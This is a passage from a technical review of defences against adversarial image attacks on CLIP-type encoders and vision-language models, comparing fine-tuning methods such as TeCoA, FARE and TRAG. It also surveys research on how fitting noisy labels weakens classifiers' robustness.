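If 75 independent attacks all fail, they rule out a success rate above 3.9% at 95% confidence. But Malik and colleagues ran their 75 targeted attacks on only 25 images, with three target texts each, and an image that resists one target may well resist the others. If the three results for each image always agreed, the study would have only 25 independent trials, and its failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 11%. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target texts on 25 images each. Their 150 failed attacks on FARE rule out an overall success rate above 2% if the trials are independent. For any single target text, the 25 failures rule out only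 a rate above 11%.

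## How does adversarial fine-tuning work, and what does it cost?

Researchers usually adversarially fine-tune a CLIP-type model by updating the image encoder and leaving the text encoder unchanged. The two basic methods are TeCoA, which moves an attacked image's vector towards the vector for its class label's text, and FARE, which moves it towards the vector that the original encoder gives the clean image. Both make the encoder much harder to mislead but usually lower its accuracy on clean images.

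### The two objectives

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It turns the 1,000 class names of ImageNet into sentences such as "a photo of a beagle", each with a fixed text vector v_k. With u_θ(x) as the vector that the encoder being trained gives image x, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),v_{y_i})/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(u_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),v_k)/\tau)}$$

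This is ordinary adversarial training applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The loss is low when the attacked photo has a clearly higher cosine similarity to its own class than to the other 999.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. With u₀ as the original encoder, which stays frozen, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|u_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-u_0(x_i)\|^2$$

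The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so if the worst-case distance is small, the new encoder's vector for the clean image must also be close to the original encoder's vector.

An example with made-up three-dimensional vectors shows how the objectives differ. The two training classes are "beagle", with text vector (1, 0, 0), and "basset hound", with (0, 1, 0). The text "a photo of a sofa" has the vector (0, 0, 1) but isn't a training class. The original encoder maps a clean photo of a beagle on a sofa to (3, 1, 4). An attack changes this to (1, 3, 4), so the model classifies the photo as "basset hound". The other rows of the table are outputs that a fine-tuned encoder might give for the same attacked photo. The TeCoA loss uses CLIP's scaling factor of 100.

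| Vector for the attacked photo | Cosine with "beagle" | Cosine with "basset hound" | Cosine with "sofa" | TeCoA loss | FARE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 4), before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 39.2 | 8 |
| (3, 1, 4) | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 | almost 0 | 0 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | almost 0 | 26 |
| (30, 10, 40) | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 | almost 0 | 2,106 |

The TeCoA loss is almost the same for the last three vectors. Training could therefore produce (6, 0, 0), which identifies the dog but loses all information about the sofa, or (30, 10, 40), which has the right direction but is ten times too long. Only (3, 1, 4) has a FARE loss of zero.

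A weakness of FARE is that its loss measures how far the vector has moved, whether or not the movement changes the answer. The loss is therefore higher for (6, 0, 0), which gives the correct answer, than for (1, 3, 4), which gives the wrong one.

### How class labels lead to overfitting

The first TeCoA experiments used a weak attack. According to Waseda and colleagues, Mao and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data with two-step PGD at 1/255. Mao and colleagues reported that average robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 other datasets was more than 31 points higher than CLIP's. Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA with ten-step PGD for only two passes, and their version did significantly better than the original on ImageNet and other datasets.

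For their main comparison, they trained the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14 with both methods on ImageNet photos. They tested each encoder on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two APGD attacks of 100 steps each. The table shows the budget used in training beside each method's name.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
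|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA trained at 2/255 classified clean ImageNet photos better than CLIP did, but its clean accuracy on the other datasets fell by 13 points. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's make and model, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA but only to 70.5% with FARE. TeCoA's loss uses ImageNet labels, so it trains the encoder to separate 1,000 particular classes and does nothing to preserve differences that matter only for other classes.

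FARE avoids overfitting to the labels but still depends on the training images. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, TeCoA lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 26.1%, and FARE lowered it to 25.4%. FARE keeps an image's vector close to the original CLIP vector only if the image resembles those it was trained on, and few ImageNet photos look like satellite images.

### Using a robust encoder in an LVLM

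Like LEAF's text encoder, FARE's image encoder produces vectors close to the original encoder's, so a developer can use it in an LVLM without retraining the projection layer or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 and averaged its scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. On clean images, the average fell from 76.2 with CLIP to 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under the group's staged attack at 4/255, the average was 1.0 with CLIP, 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA.

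The new encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't there. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions fell less, from 64.5% with CLIP to 62.3% with FARE and 59.9% with TeCoA.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the vectors close preserves their similarity to every text, including texts that played no part in training. If the new vector for an image is at distance d from the old one, and the longer of the two has length ℓ, no cosine with a text can change by more than

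$$\frac{2d}{\ell}$$

This guarantee is weak in practice. In the earlier beagle example, "beagle" led "basset hound" by 0.05. To guarantee that the answer stays the same, each cosine must change by less than 0.025, so d must be less than 1.25% of ℓ. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Guan and Zhang measured the actual distance for a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. After they scaled every vector to length 1, the average squared distance on clean images was 0.16, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 40% of the length. FARE preserves most answers because the vectors seldom move in the most damaging direction, and the theorem does not guarantee that.

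FARE also copies the faults of the original vectors, because it uses them as targets. If CLIP places a clean photo of a beagle closer to "basset hound" than to "beagle", FARE trains the new encoder to do the same. It probably preserves CLIP's sensitivity to written words for the same reason. The new encoder works only in models built on the old one, so an LVLM with a different encoder needs its own fine-tuning.

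### Combining labels with the original model

Later methods try to keep TeCoA's supervision while limiting how much the encoder changes. PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), adds a term to TeCoA's loss that keeps the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities close to the original model's. The paper's experiments used TinyImageNet, a small dataset with 200 classes.

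Cui, Guan and Zhang compare such methods by the movements they penalise. Let Δr be the difference between the new vector for the attacked image and the original vector for the clean one, after scaling both to length 1. Each method's penalty is, at least approximately,

$$\Delta r^{\top} M\,\Delta r$$

where the matrix M gives some directions more weight than others. Matching the vectors themselves, as FARE does, weights every direction equally. Matching predictions penalises only movements that change how the image compares with the candidate texts. In the made-up example, it would penalise a shift from "beagle" towards "basset hound" but could miss the loss of the sofa.

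Their own method, TRAG, is designed to find directions that are likely to matter for other texts too. They work out how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in the input vectors of each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and penalise image movements in those directions more heavily. For each image, they give the most weight to the class names that the original model scores as most relevant.

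They trained the smaller ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with each method and tested it on 16 datasets, including ImageNet, with two 20-step APGD attacks. The training and test budgets were the same. Undefended CLIP had a clean accuracy of 65.6% and a robust accuracy of 0.4% at 2/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
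| PMG-AFT | 59.6% / 42.7% | 54.1% / 32.0% | 42.0% / 17.6% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

TRAG has the best result in every column, but its choice of directions explains little of its lead. When Cui, Guan and Zhang replaced it with plain vector matching and kept the class labels, clean accuracy was 58.7% and robust accuracy was 34.4% at 2/255. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore comes from combining the labels with a limit on movement. TRAG's average is also slightly inflated because it includes ImageNet, whose labels TRAG used in training. Without ImageNet, its lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7.

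A robust classifier does not always make a good encoder for an LVLM. AGFT, an earlier method from the same group, trains on the original model's softened predictions. With ViT-L/14 at 2/255, its robust classification accuracy was 46.8%, slightly above FARE's 45.0%. But inside LLaVA, its COCO captions scored only 38.4 under the staged attack at 2/255, compared with 70.1 for FARE and 73.5 for TRAG. Schlarmann and colleagues had suggested that methods based on cosine similarity fail in LVLMs partly because they ignore a vector's length. TRAG's penalty also ignores length and still works, so changes in direction may matter more than changes in length.

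Labels can also make things worse. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine FARE's loss with captions in a method called DAFT. Its loss for an attacked image is

$$\max\big(\cos(u,v^-)-\cos(u,v^+)+a,\;0\big)+\gamma\,\|u-u_0(x)\|^2$$

where u is the new vector for the attacked image, v⁺ is its caption's vector, and v⁻ is the most similar of the other captions in the batch. The margin a sets how far ahead the correct caption must be, and γ sets the weight of FARE's term.

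Every method was trained on COCO with ViT-L/14 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The methods were then tested on 1,000 images from each of 11 datasets, using two 100-step APGD attacks.

| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1% | 26.5% | 16.8% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

DAFT gained slightly more than a point of robust accuracy over FARE and lost about a point of clean accuracy. Similarly, the average score for LLaVA's captions at 4/255 rose from 30.6 to 32.7, while the clean score fell from 82.7 to 80.8. Differences this small could change with a second training run.

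When Wang and colleagues replaced captions with category labels, robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 38.9% to 26.5%, well below FARE's. But labels helped when Cui, Guan and Zhang added them to vector matching. One likely reason for the difference is that COCO has only 80 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000. COCO photos also often show several objects, so a single category describes them poorly.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in another way. They train a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side and repeatedly average their weights into a third. Extra loss terms keep the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, because averaging the weights of very different models can produce a poor model. The paper reports that the combined encoder does better than either encoder trained alone.

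### Training fewer weights

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small set of extra inputs. In the text version, a few learned vectors p₁ to p_m replace the words "a photo of a" before each class name. Training solves the same min-max problem as ordinary adversarial training. A visual version adds learned inputs to the image side instead. Mao and colleagues found that visual prompts worked better than fine-tuning when training had no text guidance, and worse when it did. Text prompts move only the class vectors, so an attacker can still move the image's vector as far as before. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that learned prompts often transfer poorly and need retraining for new datasets or categories.

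Low-rank adaptation freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 1,024 × 1,024 and B and A share an inner dimension of 8, training changes 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. This saves memory and restricts how the model can change, but it does little to reduce the time spent on attacks, because every PGD step still passes through the whole encoder.

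Nie and colleagues restrict training further, because they found that most of the robustness in fine-tuned encoders comes from the first layers. They replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one at a time with FARE's, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a set of object photos, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% when they replaced only the layer that turns image patches into vectors. It reached 80.7% when they also replaced the first attention module, which mixes information between patches. Replacing later layers added little.

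They attribute this to two changes in FARE's first layers. The first layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail. The first attention module then gives nearly the same output for every image. Its outputs for random photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both changes in an otherwise frozen CLIP model. It filters fine detail out of the image and then replaces the first attention module's output h with

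$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

where A is the same for every image. In the strongest version, R-Adapt+, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and the researchers train A on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photos, 640 times fewer than FARE used. Over 16 datasets, they report 10.8 points more clean accuracy than FARE and 4.4 points more robust accuracy:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
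| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

The clean result is a real advantage, but the robust figures are doubtful. FARE loses only 3.4 points under attack at 4/255 in these tests, but it lost 28.7 in its own paper. Different datasets are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the attacks here were probably much weaker. R-Adapt+ also did worse under PGD than under APGD, even though APGD is usually the stronger attack. Using each method's lower score reduces the lead over FARE from 4.4 points to 0.7. Nie and colleagues also don't describe an adaptive attack designed to defeat the filter and the fixed output.

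The same doubt applies to the finding about early layers. The small accuracy losses here resemble FARE's small losses on images made to mislead ordinary CLIP. If the attacks did not target each mixed encoder directly, replacing the first layer might have made the altered images less effective without making the encoder robust. Attacking each mixed encoder directly would show whether it is robust.

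### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a modest amount of computation. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE uses about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. Cui, Guan and Zhang trained ViT-B/32 on two consumer graphics cards in about three hours with FARE and four with TeCoA or TRAG. The bigger drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images, which affects every user, even when there is no attack.

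The loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. In Cui, Guan and Zhang's tests, training with TRAG lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by 1.9 points at 1/255, 6.0 points at 2/255 and 11.1 points at 4/255. At a fixed budget, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original vectors raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

Whether the added robustness is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. At 2/255, FARE loses 8.5 points on clean images and gains 29.0 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, it gives more correct answers than CLIP only when attackers have altered more than about 23% of the images. For TRAG, the figure is about 15%. Few ordinary services face attacks on that scale. But an attacker chooses which errors to cause, so fine-tuning may be worthwhile for a content filter or a payment system even if attacks are much rarer.

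Some conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable in principle. Suppose two images of different classes differ by no more than 8/255 at every pixel. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can turn both into the same image, and no model can then classify both correctly. Clear photos of different objects are rarely that similar. People still recognise the dog in a photo altered by 4/255, so a model can be both accurate and robust on most photos.

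Current models may still have to give up useful information to become robust. An attacker can easily change the faint details a model may use to tell similar classes apart, and adversarial training makes the encoder rely on those details less. FARE's drops in accuracy partly fit this explanation. When trained at 4/255, it lost 21 points of clean accuracy on flower species and 14 on car models, but only 3 on STL-10's ten broad categories. However, it lost 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, where the categories are also broad but the images are very small and blurry. Unfamiliar images are therefore probably another cause.

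Better methods can avoid part of the loss, since TRAG has higher clean and robust accuracy than FARE at all three budgets. Nie and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's deeper layers with FARE's steadily lowered clean accuracy on flowers, food and cars, which they attribute to overfitting to ImageNet. Still, none of these methods matches CLIP's average clean accuracy. Nearly all of them fine-tune on about a million images or fewer, while CLIP learned from 400 million, so these experiments can't show how much of the remaining loss would disappear with adversarial training on far more varied data.

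## Why can fitting noisy labels leave a model open to attack?

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation. It often does little harm to accuracy on new images, which is why researchers speak of "benign overfitting", but it may leave the network open to attack. Suppose a network has learned to answer "teapot" for one mislabelled photo of a beagle. That exact photo will probably never come up again, so the error hardly affects average accuracy. But an attacker who can alter a very similar beagle photo until it matches the mislabelled one will get the answer "teapot".

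The experiments on this question use image classifiers trained on class labels, and none of them tests a vision-language model. They also don't show whether a CLIP-type model fits the errors in its captions at all.

### The interpolation argument

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an artificial classifier. It classifies every possible image correctly except the mislabelled training images, for which it outputs the wrong labels it was trained on. A new image is almost never identical to one of those, so clean accuracy is essentially perfect. But if most images can be changed into a mislabelled one within the perturbation budget, robust accuracy is close to zero.

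How often this happens depends on the amount of data. Take a region of image space that contains only beagles, is narrower than the attack radius, and holds 0.01% of the data. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a training example has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 of being both in the region and mislabelled. With m training examples, the probability that the region contains at least one mislabelled example is

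$$1-(1-0.000005)^m$$

This is about 22% for 50,000 examples and 99% for a million. One mislabeled example is enough to make every image in the region vulnerable, because the attacker can move any of them onto it. If the whole dataset consisted of 10,000 regions like this, a model that fitted every label would be open to attack on average on at least 22% of images with the smaller training set and at least 99% with the larger one, which contains more mislabeled examples.

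Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem for data of this kind, in which each region contains a single class and a minimum share of the images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both conditions. They assume that there are two classes, that the m training images are independent draws from the same distribution as the test images, and that each label is flipped independently with probability η. Let C be any bounded region of image space, μ(C) the share of images that fall in it, and N the number of boxes of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If

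$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels can be misled on at least a share μ(C)/4 of images by an attack with budget ε. The theorem makes no assumption about the type of model or how it was trained.

The proof finds boxes that hold a reasonable share of the images of one class and shows that each probably contains a mislabelled example of that class. The guarantee is conservative because the proof ignores sparse boxes and the other class. In the example with 10,000 regions and 5% noise, it requires about 21 million examples for 95% confidence and guarantees only that a quarter of images are vulnerable. The earlier theorem, which relies on each region having one class and an equal share of the data, requires about 2.4 million examples and guarantees that all images are vulnerable.

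### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theorem is of almost no direct use for real images because they have so many pixel values. Covering every possible 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit takes so many boxes that Paleka and Sanyal estimate the theorem would need more than 10^784 training examples at a budget of 0.2, yet label noise has a clear effect with about 50,000. Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, which reduces the number of examples needed, but Paleka and Sanyal's calculations suggest that the reduction is not large enough for photos.

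They also show that no equally general theorem can be stronger. For points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, they construct a classifier that fits 1.01^d noisy examples and stays almost fully robust. With d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a small CIFAR-10 photo, that is about 19 trillion examples. So fitting wrong labels need not make a model vulnerable when the data are this sparse.

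The difference probably comes from how neural networks fit a wrong label. The artificial classifier changes its answer at a single point, but a network may change it over a much wider area, including images that look like a photo with added noise and never occur naturally. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie along a line. A wrong label creates a T-shaped region of wrong answers that touches the line at one point and spreads out just above it. Ordinary points on the line are still classified correctly, but an attacker can push any point beneath the top of the T up into this region. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that simple neural networks need far fewer examples than the general theorem requires.

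A recent theoretical result reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each training value is a smooth function of the input plus random noise ξ. If a model passes within δ of every training value, its worst-case error under attack includes an extra term:

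$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For each input x, the attacker can choose the training point within distance r whose noise is largest, and the model has reproduced nearly all of that noise. A larger training set puts more points within that distance, so the largest error tends to grow. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size", and a model that fits the data loosely enough avoids it.

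The table gives the median squared error from one-dimensional simulations that tested this idea, using 80 training points with inputs between −2 and 2. The local polynomial smooths out the noise. The next two rows are for the same curve with its values at the training points moved closer to the data.

| Model | No attack | Input moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
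| Same curve, moved to within about 0.9 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local average that fits every value exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer neural network that fits every value exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three models are equally accurate without an attack, but under attack, the one that fits the noise most closely has three times the error of the smooth curve.

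This theory doesn't explain the results on images either. It assumes that inputs are spread over the whole input space. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos were spread evenly over all possible images of that size, an attacker would need to be able to change each pixel value by about half its full range to have one training photo within reach on average. Common attack budgets are about 3% of the range.

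### Experiments with random wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the argument on a very simple task. They took one picture of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at 64/255.

With little pixel noise, all the images of each digit were nearly identical. The network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest, so it did not fit their labels and stayed robust. With more pixel noise, it could recognise individual images and fitted all the labels. At the highest level of pixel noise, the network made almost no mistakes on clean test images but many more under attack, for a range of label noise rates. The successful adversarial examples also clustered around mislabelled training images in the network's internal vectors,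 as the argument predicts. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers gave random labels to varying shares of the training set and trained a larger network for 60 passes through the data. As the share of random labels grew, error under a 20-step PGD attack rose sharply, while error on clean images rose much more slowly.

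Paleka and Sanyal trained a DenseNet121 network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. The figures here are approximate readings from the resulting graph. With 10% label noise, robust accuracy was about 20% at a budget of 0.004, or roughly 1/255. With 70% noise, it was already about 20% at 0.001, a change too small to store in an ordinary image file. Label noise therefore greatly reduced the change an attacker needed. However, these networks had no defence, and undefended networks usually fail at larger budgets such as 8/255 even when their labels are clean.

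### Human mistakes do less harm

Paleka and Sanyal compared random label errors with human ones, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each photo and the majority label was used. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained ResNet-34 networks to fit every label in three settings: with the human errors, with random errors at the same rates, and with the original labels.

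On both datasets, human errors harmed robustness less than random ones. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

They suggest that people tend to mislabel unusual photos, such as the beagle half hidden behind a curtain. Few other photos are similar enough for an attacker to change them into that one. A random error is just as likely to affect a typical beagle photo, which has many others similar to it. They checked this with a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. The photos that people mislabelled had higher scores than average, so they were less typical. Human errors may also be easier to fit without distorting the model, because people usually confuse classes that look alike.

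Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar difference in adversarially trained networks. They ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos by how often networks got them wrong during training. Giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest photos steadily reduced robust accuracy as training went on, while doing the same to the 5,000 hardest barely changed it. Clean accuracy fell in both cases.

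Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could add wrong labels to a dataset to make a model vulnerable without lowering its test accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random label errors can be nearly as harmful as carefully placed ones when a model fits every label. If the attacker's budget doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor, random noise makes at least half as many images vulnerable as the most harmful placement would. This is a worst-case result, and the human labels show that errors concentrated on unusual images can be much less harmful.

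### Adversarially trained models reject some wrong labels

Adversarial training requires the network to predict the assigned label across the whole box around an image. This makes a wrong label much harder to fit when similar images have the correct one, so the network may not fit it.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST. A network with ordinary training fitted all of the labels. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 994 of the random labels but only three of the others. It still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels.

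On the original CIFAR-10 and MNIST, adversarially trained networks also fit none of the labelling errors that Sanyal and colleagues had found by eye. They failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual photos too, which makes them worse at recognising similar test photos. As the researchers strengthened the attack used to train a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on clean training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on clean test images. Failing to learn unusual examples probably accounts for part of that drop.

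With enough training, these networks do fit many of the difficult examples. Lee and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest photos if they were in its training set, but scored 0% if they were not. It had memorised these photos without learning anything that helped it classify others like them. Removing the 10,000 hardest photos from training made the network more robust:

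| Photos removed from CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The 1.6-point gain in robust accuracy came with a 2.5-point drop in clean accuracy. Removing more than the hardest 20% of photos made robust accuracy fall again, so some difficult photos are useful. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes earlier work that found a similar distinction among unusual examples. Memorising some of them improved clean accuracy with little effect on robustness, while memorising others made the network worse on typical images.

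### Clean labels are not enough

Correcting every label would not make an ordinary network robust. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were more robust than ordinary ones even without label noise in the data. They argue that ordinary training favours simple boundaries between classes, which can pass very close to the images they separate.

For example, data points might form small clusters on a grid, with classes alternating between neighbouring clusters. If the dataset happens to contain only clusters near a diagonal, a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, but it runs close to many points. A boundary that winds between the clusters would stay farther from the points of both classes.

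More detailed labels can encourage a network to learn such a boundary. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100's broad categories and another on its 100 specific classes, then added up the second network's class scores within each broad category. The network trained on specific classes made fewer errors under attack at every budget they tried. Broad labels are also a form of weak supervision, which Zhou calls inexact, and they can reduce robustness even when they are all correct.

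Discouraging memorisation may improve robustness even when most labels are correct. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by testing whether a network can predict random labels attached to its training images, which it can do only by recognising individual images. A training penalty based on this measure improved an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under three attacks at 1/255. Without the penalty, its accuracy under PGD was 16.6%. The attack budget is small, and the penalty may help for reasons other than reduced memorisation, but the test extends the evidence to a much larger dataset than CIFAR.

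### Adversarial training creates label noise of its own

Adversarial training gives an attacked image the same label as the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label is sometimes not quite right. Suppose an attack makes a beagle photo look slightly more like a basset hound, and an ideal classifier's probability for "beagle" drops from 100% to 90%. The training label still treats "beagle" as 100% certain. Over many similar photos, this has the same effect as labelling 10% of them wrongly.

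They prove a lower limit on this hidden noise. Leaving out a small term for sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average probability that an ideal classifier gives to the assigned label on clean images. L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest values of its curvature. For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the formula does not guarantee any noise.

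The formula applies to attacks computed from an ideal classifier. Dong and colleagues extend it to real networks by showing that an adversarially trained network approximates the ideal one. That guarantee is weak if training images lie far apart compared with the attack radius, as photos usually do, so the experiments are more persuasive than the proof.

In one experiment, researchers altered a set of CIFAR-10 photos once, kept the original labels, and trained a network normally on the altered photos. With alterations of up to 16/255, test error fell and then rose again during training, which is typical of noisy labels. Random noise of up to 80/255 did not produce this pattern, so large changes to the images are not enough to cause it.

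Hidden label noise could explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training and then falls. The drop often starts when the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, is reduced. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with a version that uses softer labels, which mix the original labels with the probabilities predicted by a network they had already trained adversarially. They trained ResNet-18 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack.

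| Dataset | Standard, best point | Standard, end of training | Softer labels, best point | Softer labels, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell almost six points from its peak during standard training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%, so tracking clean accuracy alone would have missed the decline. Training on softer labels from a model nearly eliminated the loss of robust accuracy, as one would expect if the original labels were too certain.

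Lee and colleagues offer a related explanation. In their tests, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the hardest training photos. The two explanations are consistent if the hardest photos are also the most ambiguous, because an attack then makes their labels even less accurate. Dong and colleagues also found that a larger network's robust error fell again after more than 1,000 passes through the data, which resembles the behaviour of ordinary networks trained on noisy labels.

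This kind of robust overfitting is probably less of a problem in adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, because the training is much shorter, though only a direct test could confirm it. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE, which uses no class labels, for only two passes through ImageNet, whereas Lee and colleagues saw robust overfitting start after about 100 passes through CIFAR-10.

### How injecting noise can help

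Deliberately adding label noise could help adversarial training, even if hidden label noise harms it. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) randomly changes a share of the labels at the start of each pass through the data, beginning at 5%. It increases the share whenever robust accuracy on a separate validation set falls, up to a maximum of 60% in the main version.

Ordinary label noise stays fixed throughout training, so a network can memorise that one beagle photo has the label "teapot". It can't do so if the errors change between passes, and the same photo is a "teapot" in one pass, a "beagle" in the next ten and a "sofa" after that. The correct label is still the most common one over time, and the changing errors make it harder for the network to become too certain about any single photo.

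On average, this is equivalent to label smoothing, which gives the correct class most of the weight and spreads the rest evenly over the others. But label smoothing did much less to prevent robust overfitting. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adaptive smoothing changes the amount of smoothing on the schedule NoiLIn uses for its noise.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training |
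|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.09% | 43.30% |
| Fixed label smoothing | 48.60% | 43.44% |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 48.68% | 45.23% |
| NoiLIn | 48.74% | 47.93% |

Most of NoiLIn's advantage at the end of training therefore seems to come from the randomness itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing labels expose the network to more varied training signals, but acknowledge they can't fully explain the benefit.

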